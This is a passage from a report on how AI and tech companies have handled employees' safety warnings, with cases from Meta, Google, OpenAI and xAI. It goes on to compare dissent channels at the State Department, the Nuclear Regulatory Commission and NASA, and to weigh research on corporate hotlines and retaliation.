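Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, also used a contract against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations and, according to Transformer, enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. On stage in London later that year, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached Facebook and let the other speaker answer.

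According to the Future of Life Institute, the British MP Louise Haigh said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it. This is a reasonable argument about contracts, but it doesn't address the public's interest in what she knows. A company that thinks a book is false can sue for defamation and argue about the facts, whereas a non-disparagement agreement can penalise true criticism as well as false.

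The Future of Life Institute adds that the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, found some of Meta's clauses illegally broad. Meta's use of the contract against Wynn-Williams is suppression by this report's definition, even if a court would uphold the contract.

### Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google in 2020 began over an academic paper. Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written it with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. They argued that large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudices from datasets too large for anyone to check. They also warned that readers could see fluent text and wrongly believe the models understood it. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

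Gebru's manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication, according to AIWI. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what exactly they had said, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minority staff. On 2 December a manager told her that Google accepted her resignation and that it would take effect immediately, because parts of that email were inconsistent with what the company expected of a manager.

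Gebru says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff she had resigned. He said reviewers had been given one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Several colleagues found this unconvincing. One, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive information and never for how well they surveyed earlier research.

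Gebru had offered to leave Google on certain terms, and the company ended her employment before they had agreed on a date. Most people would probably call that a dismissal, though Google could cite her email to support calling it a resignation.

Dean's criticism of the paper's references may have been correct, but an author can add missing references, and Google demanded a withdrawal. Outside experts later reviewed the paper for an academic conference, which published it in March 2021. Google therefore used its control of publication to try to stop a warning about its own technology from appearing under its employees' names. It did not have to prove the warning wrong, because the rules gave it the final say over what its researchers published.

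Shane Jones's case at Microsoft turned out less badly, because he got part of what he wanted. Jones warned that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and he eventually took his concern to the US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft kept the product on sale but updated some of its safety features.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

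Google's review could stop people from publishing only while they worked there, whereas OpenAI's exit agreements restricted what former employees could say for the rest of their lives.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later helped write the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign when he left. AIWI says he put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth.

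Kokotajlo said he had already urged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" and spend more on safeguards. Altman appeared to agree, but very little changed, according to Sherry in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. The exit agreement would have stopped Kokotajlo from telling anyone about this.

Altman responded to the Vox report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and bore his signature. Futurism's *Former OpenAI Employee Rages Against Sam Altman* reports that Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, later told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the clause. The signature shows that Altman approved the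 documents, but executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. Whether or not he had read it, OpenAI had the power to take the equity, and its departing staff knew this.

OpenAI could deter people from speaking without using the power. Someone deciding whether to speak had to weigh a small chance of changing the company against the possible loss of most of their savings. The secrecy clause also made it hard for them to find out whether others had refused to comply.

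A few days after the first report, OpenAI removed the clauses from its exit documents. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. AIWI cites a forum post saying that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Five is a minimum, because most people have no reason to announce their release. Anthropic, which had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, publicly dropped them in July 2024.

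That month, insiders also complained to the SEC about other terms in OpenAI's contracts. They said staff appeared to need the company's permission before taking concerns to regulators, and had to give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for information. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact the agency. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators, and it published its policy on raising concerns a few months later.

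These agreements are the clearest case of suppression at an AI company, because OpenAI's own documents contained the threat and the company withdrew it within days after it became public.

### Computing power and a security memo

Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week that Vox published its first report. He and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, had led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

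Leike wrote on social media that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

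Leike's complaint about resources when he left OpenAI was stronger than the usual budget dispute because the company had publicly promised his team a share of its computing power over four years. Unnamed sources told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI never gave the team its full share, but the team lasted less than a year, so OpenAI could have argued that the rest was still to come.

Withholding resources can weaken a warning without silencing anyone, as the manager would do by denying the engineer computing time for new cyberattack tests. There is no public evidence that OpenAI limited Leike's computing power to weaken his warnings, and competition from paying products is enough to explain the limits. He seems to have left because he lost a disagreement.

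OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team, a month earlier. He said in a June 2024 interview that he had written a memo warning that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets, and that he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. He said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board, and told him when it fired him that this was a major reason.

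The immediate reason for his dismissal was a leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. It also disputed his description of the security incident, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

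By Aschenbrenner's account of the conversation, OpenAI punished him for going over his managers' heads to the directors, whose job is to oversee management, while by OpenAI's account it enforced a rule about confidential documents. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which account is correct, though OpenAI has confirmed that he raised his concerns with the board before it fired him.

### The call that OpenAI did not make

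Some warnings at AI companies concern a user rather than a model. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young woman in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, for conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

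The Wall Street Journal first reported that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities. Summaries of that report differ on who decided against it. Fortune (2026) says the group itself did, while The Standard says that some employees urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities and the leaders refused. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* also attributes the decision to management.

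Victims' families, survivors and the government of British Columbia have since sued. They allege that the reviewers who read the conversations found a credible threat and recommended contacting the police. Thirty of the complaints, filed in September, also allege that public relations staff led by Chris Lehane overruled the safety team, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, not Lehane, and that public relations played no role. In the remarks NPR quotes, he did not deny that reviewers had recommended contacting the police.

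OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, that threshold then required a "credible and imminent" threat. The company has also argued that reporting people too readily could cause harm. That is a fair point, because many people write about violence in fiction or in anger, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone who has done nothing. OpenAI's lawyers add that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

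On these facts, the employees who wanted to call the police lost a disagreement about the threshold for doing so. Neither side has alleged that OpenAI punished them or kept their view from the people deciding. If the claim about Lehane is true, the decision looks much worse, because someone concerned with the company's image overruled people trained to judge threats, but it would still be an ordinary decision rather than an act of silencing.

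OpenAI's later statements partly support the employees. Two weeks after the shooting, the company said that changes to its rules would have sent such messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. Neither statement shows that the original decision was unreasonable given what people knew in June 2025. Judging that would also require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had closed and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. On 17 December, a judge is due to hear a request to open the court records, which may clarify what the reviewers recommended.

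### Dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who had worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru reports that, in his complaint, Kim says he was fired in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to senior leaders about AI safety, and accuses his manager of refusing to install the safeguards he proposed. The companies had not commented when the suit became public. The timing is suspicious if Kim's account is accurate, but no court has tested it.

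More evidence is available about OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked the three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. Some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

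The three researchers give different reasons for their firing. Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says OpenAI told him only that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once had access to it for her work and the IT department had failed to remove that access. All three say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled.

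OpenAI says the fired researchers broke its rules more than once and that their misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. The leaders gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private.

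The company's concern about secrecy is plausible. Anthropic gave METR staff wide access to its systems that autumn but still withheld the designs of its models because it thought they were likely to leak. The disappearing messages are ambiguous, since people use them both to hide misconduct and to protect ordinary privacy. The researchers had also been criticising OpenAI openly for some time. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. Their criticism could show that OpenAI tolerated dissent, or it could have given the company a motive to fire them.

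Aschenbrenner and the three researchers all worked on safety, and OpenAI accused all four of mishandling information. Critics see a pretext. But safety researchers may also break such rules more often, because they have more reason to talk to outsiders. Suppose they make up 5% of a company's staff and are ten times as likely as their colleagues to share something they shouldn't. They would then account for

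(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 34%

of the violations. A company that enforced its rules evenly would fire many safety researchers, and people outside would see exactly what they would expect to see if it were punishing critics.

An outsider would need to know how the company treats employees who share similar information for other reasons, such as a researcher who discusses a model's design with a friend at another firm, to distinguish the two. OpenAI could let an independent person compare the cases without publishing them. Until it does, the researchers have to defend themselves against unspecified charges.

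### Sixteen anonymous disclosures

If speaking under their own names is risky, people may talk to journalists anonymously. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised concerns about AI through the press. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI.

One of them closely resembles the engineer's doubt about the cyberattack tests. In April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut its safety testing of major models from months to days and had tested earlier versions rather than the ones it released. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient and the versions it tested were essentially the same as the final ones.

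In August 2025 a leaked document of about 200 pages showed that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The company's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages and said they were mistakes that contradicted its policies. An internal channel for raising concerns might not have helped much, because the people who would normally review such a concern had already approved the document.

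To find leakers, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that could read staff emails, documents and messages, and used it to work out which employees had seen the information in a news story. Any company with valuable secrets will investigate leaks, but a tool like this can't distinguish a leaked trade secret from a warning, and employees who hear about it may keep quiet about both.

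AIWI concludes that anonymous reports now far outnumber public ones. The comparison is rough because it counts stories rather than people, and one story relied on more than 30 current and former xAI workers. AIWI also didn't contact any of the companies involved. Some of the disclosures reveal only that staff were uneasy, not that a dissenter was overruled. The disclosures are better evidence of what employees will tell a journalist than of how often companies suppress warnings.

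### Which warnings companies suppressed

The cases can be sorted by the main method that the company used, or that the dissenter says it used.

| Case | Method | Suppression or lost disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, Microsoft | Ordinary decision the other way | Lost disagreement |
| Haugen, Facebook | Decisions the other way; research kept private | Lost disagreement inside; findings withheld from the public |
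| Wynn-Williams, Meta | Contract | Suppression |
| Gebru, Google | Control of publication, then the end of her job | Suppression of the paper; departure disputed |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Contract | Suppression, since withdrawn |
| Leike, OpenAI | Loss of resources | Lost disagreement |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Dismissal | Disputed |
| Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI | Ordinary decision the other way | Lost disagreement, on present evidence |
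| Kim, xAI | Dismissal | Untested claim |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Dismissal | Disputed |

The clear cases of suppression all involve a contract or a demand to withdraw a paper, and the contested ones all involve a dismissal. This probably reflects what can be proved more than how companies behave. Anyone can read a clause that forbids criticism, but whether a dismissal was suppression depends on the manager's motive, and a manager may have several. Punishment would therefore be harder to prove if a company dismissed a critic for breaking a rule than if it wrote the threat into an agreement.

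As with the Challenger engineers, a ban on retaliation would not have helped Harris, Leike or the employees who wanted to call the Canadian police, because nobody is known to have punished them. They needed decision-makers who would listen more carefully, or who had less to lose by agreeing with them.

### What it cost the companies

Several of the companies lost experienced people to competitors. Leike and Markov went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Harris from Microsoft to CrowdStrike. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru at Google, resigned about four months after she left. Three of the six people whose cases AIWI describes by name have since founded organisations that hold AI companies to account.

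Leaks can also make a company less open internally. After Haugen's disclosures, Facebook restricted access to some of the discussion groups where staff had debated product safety. Employees who had done nothing wrong could no longer argue there, so the company heard less of their criticism.

The largest legal claims concern harm to outsiders. OpenAI and Altman face 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia also wants OpenAI to help pay for a new school, to which the federal and provincial governments have each committed $100 million. The internal debate helps the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn the police and has asked the court to dismiss the claims. A company could wrongly conclude from this that it should tell reviewers to stop writing down their recommendations.

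Punishing an individual usually costs a company much less. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, a negligible sum for a company of Tesla's size. He remains unemployed, according to AIWI.

After Gebru left Google, about 7,000 people signed a letter of protest and members of Congress asked the company for an explanation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that when OpenAI fired the three researchers, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said he would demand transparency from the company.

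It is harder to show that these cases produced new laws. AIWI says Haugen's testimony directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. The EU and Britain had published drafts before she came forward, so she can't have prompted either law, though she may have affected the final texts. AIWI also links Kokotajlo's refusal to California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill, but acknowledges that his direct effect on them is unknown.

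In all six named cases, AIWI found that the company changed something. But AIWI chose them from more than 70 cases, and because it wants to encourage insiders, it has reason to pick those in which speaking out had an effect. Microsoft ignored a warning and suffered little financially. It won a share of the Pentagon contract, and its share price rose by 106% between the discovery of the SolarWinds attack and June 2024. Much of the damage fell on the customers whose data the hackers stole.

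## Whether people use formal channels, and whether using them helps

Andrew Harris reported Microsoft's sign-in flaw through a formal channel without success, but one case isn't enough to judge how well such channels usually work. The AI companies' channels are new, and the companies publish almost nothing about their use. Several US government agencies have run dissent channels for decades, so there is some record of how many people used them and what happened afterward.

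Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020), in *Stifling Dissent*, reviewed formal dissent channels at six agencies for the Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog. They found that the channels had few public success stories and that many employees thought using them was a waste of time or feared retaliation.

### Cables to the Secretary of State

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when leaks from the government were increasing. A diplomat who disagrees with a foreign policy can send a dissent cable to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who generally have to reply within 60 days. The diplomat can't appeal the reply, and contractors can't use the channel.

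The State Department's planning staff must reply to dissent cables but don't have to address their arguments, and former employees told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that some replies merely restate the administration's position. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat for 20 years, sent a cable about five years after the invasion of Iraq to challenge the US embassy's political strategy there. He doesn't recall a formal reply. Long afterwards, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

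Diplomats rarely use the channel. By one count, they sent 123 cables through it in its first four decades, or about three a year. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach put the usual figure at five to ten a year. The department publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell which is right.

Use of formal channels has varied with who is in charge. American diplomats sent 28 dissent cables in 1977 under President Carter, whose administration was thought to welcome them, though one prolific labour officer accounted for some of the surge. They sent 15 in 1981, Ronald Reagan's first year, and five in 1982. The two-thirds drop in 1982 probably happened because diplomats expected a worse reception, not because they found fewer faults in American policy.

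The State Department has long forbidden reprisals against people who use the channel, and its *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) made them subject to disciplinary action. In the known cases, however, the consequences for those who retaliated were mild. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, the prolific labour officer, and pushed him into retirement. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation and the Secretary of State reprimanded her, but she kept her job.

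Two confirmed cases of retaliation in half a century would be a low rate even for so few cables, and the inspector general did not substantiate the most recent formal allegations, from 2014 and 2015. But retaliation can be hard to confirm. A supervisor can prevent a promotion with a lukewarm review that nobody could prove was a punishment, and diplomats who go too long without promotion lose their jobs. Cassidy once advised a colleague not to use the channel unless this was "the issue of her career". Some users do recover. Thomas Boyatt lost his Cyprus assignment shortly after criticising US policy there in 1974, but later became an ambassador.

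Dissent cables occasionally seem to affect policy. Some people credit a 1992 protest against US inaction in Bosnia with helping bring about the 1995 peace agreement. In 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the people who wrote a cable on Syria to discuss their concerns. Other cables have been right but had no visible effect. In July 2021 diplomats in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse, and it fell a month later.

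Diplomats could still use the channel in 2026, but they had less reason to expect a sympathetic reader. In May, State Department rules still exempted messages sent through it from the review that applies to employees' public statements. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported that ten officers had received an award for their courage in using the channel to oppose the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), but the government had not reversed the decision. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, also has less influence than it did. In April it complained that the department had repeatedly sidelined it since 2025 (AFSA, 2026).

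### Panels at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, has two mechanisms for resolving internal dissent. One is the non-concurrence process, created in 2006, which lets an employee who helped write or review a draft document formally object to it before the agency adopts it. The employee gets at least one meeting and helps write an agreed statement of the issues. A senior manager then decides, and must provide a written evaluation if the employee asks for one. The employee can appeal only a ruling that the objection doesn't qualify.

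The older differing professional opinion process dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. It covers positions the agency has already adopted, and NRC rules open it to contractors as well as employees. It has five main steps:

1. The dissenter submits the objection by email, after trying to settle it informally or explaining why not. A surrogate can do this for someone who wants to stay anonymous.
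2. A programme manager checks that it qualifies and arranges a panel of at least three people. Where feasible, they have relevant expertise and work outside the chains of command of everyone involved. One should come from a list the dissenter suggests.
3. All parties agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
4. A senior official, usually the head of an office or region, decides what to do and records the decision in a memo.
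5. An agency employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, whose decision is final.

The panel only advises. The official who decides can reject its report, and may be responsible for the work in dispute. The Department of Energy copied much of this procedure but requires its officials to get approval from someone more senior before departing from a panel's recommendations.

According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which they had withdrawn one and the agency had decided 24. Between 2010 and 2018, staff filed a little over three opinions and nearly 15 non-concurrences a year. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) points out that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and that nobody can count the disagreements its staff settle informally. The number of formal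 cases can therefore rise or fall for good or bad reasons, as can the number of reports at AI companies.

Some dissents have worked. One NRC employee objected to how the agency was handling new kinds of reactor fuel. The agency rejected his objection at first, but he appealed, and in 2019 the executive director credited him with several important changes to its processes. A reporting mechanism with no appeal would probably have ended with the rejection.

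### Fear of reprisal among NRC staff

The NRC has surveyed its staff about these procedures far more openly than the State Department has. In 2014 it was encouraged that only 15% of employees would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. But in an assessment from the same year, only 36% believed that filing one didn't hurt a career, while 18% believed it did and 46% were unsure. Many people evidently say they would use a process they suspect could hurt them, and a survey can't show how many would actually use it.

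*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) cites a 2015 survey of NRC staff in which 68% felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the previous year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Nearly 80% of staff typically answer such surveys, so these figures are fairly solid evidence of what staff believe.

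Surveys of people who had used the procedures had far fewer respondents and more alarming results. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that 75% of respondents received poor performance reviews after filing non-concurrences. In 2016, all respondents who had filed differing professional opinions said they had suffered negative consequences, such as being excluded from meetings.

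The NRC had blacked out the results for differing professional opinions, but Lochbaum obtained an uncensored copy. The percentages for 2013 were multiples of 11, which suggests nine respondents. Every answer in 2016 was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent, but Lochbaum says more than one person told him privately that they had answered this way, so there were probably at least two. Answering was also voluntary, and people with a grievance had more reason to reply.

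According to Lochbaum, the NRC's study found apparently five reports of reprisal in about three years. At 18 formal dissents a year, staff would have filed about 54 in that time. If all five reports came from people who had filed one, roughly one dissenter in 11 reported a reprisal. The rate would be lower if some of those people had spoken up only in meetings, and other dissenters may have suffered reprisals without reporting them.

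Individual accounts suggest what the respondents had in mind. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three differing professional opinions, wrote that managers left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. Troy Pruett, a senior manager, complained in 2017 that executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs". A former diplomat described the State Department's dissent channel as a "nuclear option".

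### NASA's dissenting opinions

After losing the space shuttle Columbia, NASA created a process for resolving disagreements. The people who disagree first write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and its reasons. In urgent cases, they can argue orally instead. The lowest-ranking manager with authority over the issue then decides. A dissenter can appeal that decision up the chain of command as far as NASA's administrator, which has happened at least twice.

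Unlike the NRC's panel procedure, this procedure can begin before a decision is final, and managers usually wait for the outcome. They can go ahead during an appeal only if they acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. The joint document should also make it harder for a disagreement to be understated as it is passed up to senior managers, as happened before Challenger's launch, when a recommendation not to fly became "some questions and issues".

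Van Schooten and Schwellenbach list the procedure as open only to NASA's direct employees, so Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, who worked for a contractor, couldn't have used it. Contractors can use the NASA Safety Reporting System, which the agency set up in 1987 after the Challenger accident. A person mails a report to an outside company, which removes identifying details and passes it to NASA's safety officials. This would have been too slow to stop a launch the next morning. The officials can investigate, and they close a case only when the agency has finished any corrective action. People had used the system at least 808 times by July 2020, or almost 25 times a year.

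NASA keeps no central record of dissenting opinions. An employee at one centre can't find out how managers at another handled a similar case, and the agency can't say how often dissenters win.

### How often dissent changes a decision

| Channel | Type | Known use | Known effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel | Reporting | Roughly 3 to 10 a year | Isolated examples |
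| NRC non-concurrence | Resolution | Nearly 15 a year, 2010–18 | Some changes; no known rate |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Resolution | About 3 a year, 2010–18 | Some changes; no known rate |
| NASA dissenting opinion | Resolution | No central count | Not known |
| NASA Safety Reporting System | Reporting, with investigation | Almost 25 a year | Corrective action in some cases; no known rate |

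Van Schooten and Schwellenbach say that policy changes, clarifications and commendations are "not uncommon results" of the NRC's procedures, but they don't estimate how often each occurs. A researcher could try to count them using the case files that the NRC may publish at a dissenter's request. But dissenters who lost badly, or who feared for their jobs, might be less likely to request publication.

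Even an accurate success rate would be hard to interpret. If panels upheld 5% of objections, the other 95% might have been mistaken, or the panels might have been biased. If they upheld 95%, people might be filing only when they were certain to win, and keeping quiet about the doubtful cases where a review would be most useful. Harrison offers a better test. A sound objection improves a decision only if the person submits it and the reviewers then reach the right answer. If s is the share of sound objections that people submit and r is the share of those that reviewers recognise as sound, the channel catches

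s × r

of them. With s at 60% and r at 70%, it catches 42%. Raising r to 90% would help less than it seems if the reviews were so unpleasant that s fell to 40%, because the channel would then catch only 36%.

A formal channel can also encourage people to raise concerns outside it. Donald Steinberg, a former deputy administrator of USAID, remembers only one message arriving through the agency's own channel in his time there. But after he announced the channel, more people wrote directly to his office about human rights in Myanmar and Syria, perhaps because the announcement convinced them that he wanted to know. The one message that did come through the channel was from a foreign service officer, who complained that the agency employed too few Hispanic staff. It led USAID to change a hiring standard that had been filtering out a disproportionate number of minority applicants.

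Low use can also mean that a channel barely works. The part of the Food and Drug Administration that evaluates medicines has more than 5,000 employees and a panel procedure much like the NRC's. In nine years its ombudsman received two submissions and rejected both before they reached a panel. The rules admit only disputes with a significantly negative effect on public health, and deciding whether a dispute meets that test may take the kind of review that only admitted disputes receive. The NRC's senior managers broadly agreed in 2018 not to restrict entry to their own procedures.

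Harrison also found wide agreement at the NRC that the agency should keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. That is a respectable reason for a public body, but a formal answer would be little comfort to someone who thinks a reactor is unsafe.

### Copying the procedure for a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government AI project to adopt the NRC's panel procedure. She suggests drawing the panel from the project's internal audit team and letting contractors use the procedure. She also wants Congress to consider protecting people who use it, because the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints says it is "untested" whether existing law protects them.

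The main reason to copy the NRC is that disputes at AI companies are more like its disputes than the State Department's. A State Department cable usually challenges a policy that elected leaders are entitled to choose, so there may be no expert answer. A dispute about a reactor part or a model's test results is more likely to have one, and a panel can look for it. The fuel case shows that the NRC's procedure can correct an initial mistake, but there is no such evidence for most company channels.

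But the NRC regulates plants that other companies own. Its managers may dislike admitting an error, but they don't lose a product when a dissenter wins. A government AI project would both build the model and judge its safety, which makes it more like NASA. It would also probably be secret and employ a small group of specialists, so it might be hard to find panel members who understood the model and had no stake in it. Audit staff would be more independent than the dissenter's colleagues, but they would need enough technical knowledge to challenge the people who trained the model.

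The NRC has also loosened its procedure. Reforms recommended in 2018 let the deciding official appoint fewer than three panellists, or none, if a more extensive review seems unnecessary. An official confident in the original decision will often see no need for an extensive review, so anyone copying the procedure would have to decide whether to give managers that choice. The Department of Energy's rule about overriding a panel may be the better feature to copy.

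Copying the written procedure also would not remove the fear that NRC staff describe. To do that, the project's leaders would have to visibly promote people who had filed dissents.

### Hotline reports and lawsuits

Companies have much more data than agencies, but mostly about misconduct. In 2020 the accounting researchers Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben published a study of reports to internal hotlines at US public companies. They used records from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's hotline, and compared the number of reports at each company with its later fines and lawsuits. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer of both.

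Companies with more internal reports may face fewer lawsuits because reports let managers fix problems early, but good management alone could also produce this link. Suppose 100 well-run companies receive 20 reports a year per 1,000 employees, because people expect managers to act, and five of these companies face a lawsuit. Another 100 badly run companies receive reports at a quarter of that rate, and 15 face a lawsuit. The companies with four times as many reports would have a third as many lawsuits. If the badly run companies then bought better hotlines and received as many reports as the well-run ones, their managers could ignore the extra reports, and 15 companies would still face a lawsuit.

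Researchers can adjust for a company's size or industry, but they can't easily measure whether its managers listen. Fines also depend on what regulators discover, so a company that hears about a problem early could end up with fewer fines either by fixing it or by hiding it better.

Differences in wrongdoing could make hotlines look less useful than they are, because companies with more wrongdoing have more to report and more to be sued over. Welch and Stubben still found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, so whatever reduces the lawsuits must be strong enough to outweigh this effect. Their study is good evidence that a large number of reports is no reason for a board to panic. To test whether a hotline itself reduces lawsuits, a company could introduce it at randomly chosen subsidiaries first.

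The link may not extend to disagreements about risk. Most lawsuits and fines follow a broken rule, and the engineer who doubts the cyberattack tests may not be claiming that anyone broke one. If the model causes no harm, nobody will sue, even if the engineer was right to worry.

### Retaliation against people who report internally

AIWI warns insiders that, according to research by Kohn and colleagues, people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It does not follow that reporting internally carries a 90% chance of retaliation, or that it is riskier than going to a regulator.

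Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases involve people who reported internally. That 90% share doesn't show how likely internal reporters were to suffer retaliation that led to a case. The rate would be 10% if 9,000 people had reported internally, but only 0.1% if 900,000 had.

Comparing internal with outside reporting requires another missing number, the share of all reporters who report internally. If it is s, and 90% of the cases come from them, their risk relative to people who go outside is

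(0.9 ÷ s) ÷ (0.1 ÷ (1 − s))

| Share of reporters who report internally | Their risk relative to people who go outside |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as high |

The only available guide to s is the SEC's 75% figure, which covers people who received its awards. All of them went to the SEC, so the figure leaves out everyone who told a manager and stopped there. If there are many such people, s is higher than 75% and the relative risk is lower than the value in the first row.

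People who report both internally and to a regulator are also hard to classify. An employee might report a problem to a manager in March, write to the SEC in June and be fired in July. Researchers could count this as retaliation against an internal reporter, although the letter to the SEC may have prompted the firing.

Legal cases also miss a good deal of retaliation. Someone whose colleagues stop inviting them to meetings may have no claim worth bringing, and someone who warned of a danger that broke no law may have no claim at all. The risk of retaliation for internal reporting could therefore be much higher than the rate of court cases suggests. The 90% figure doesn't measure that risk, but insiders still have good reason to follow AIWI's advice and see a lawyer before raising a serious concern, because a lawyer can tell them which reports the law protects.

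### What insiders at AI companies have said

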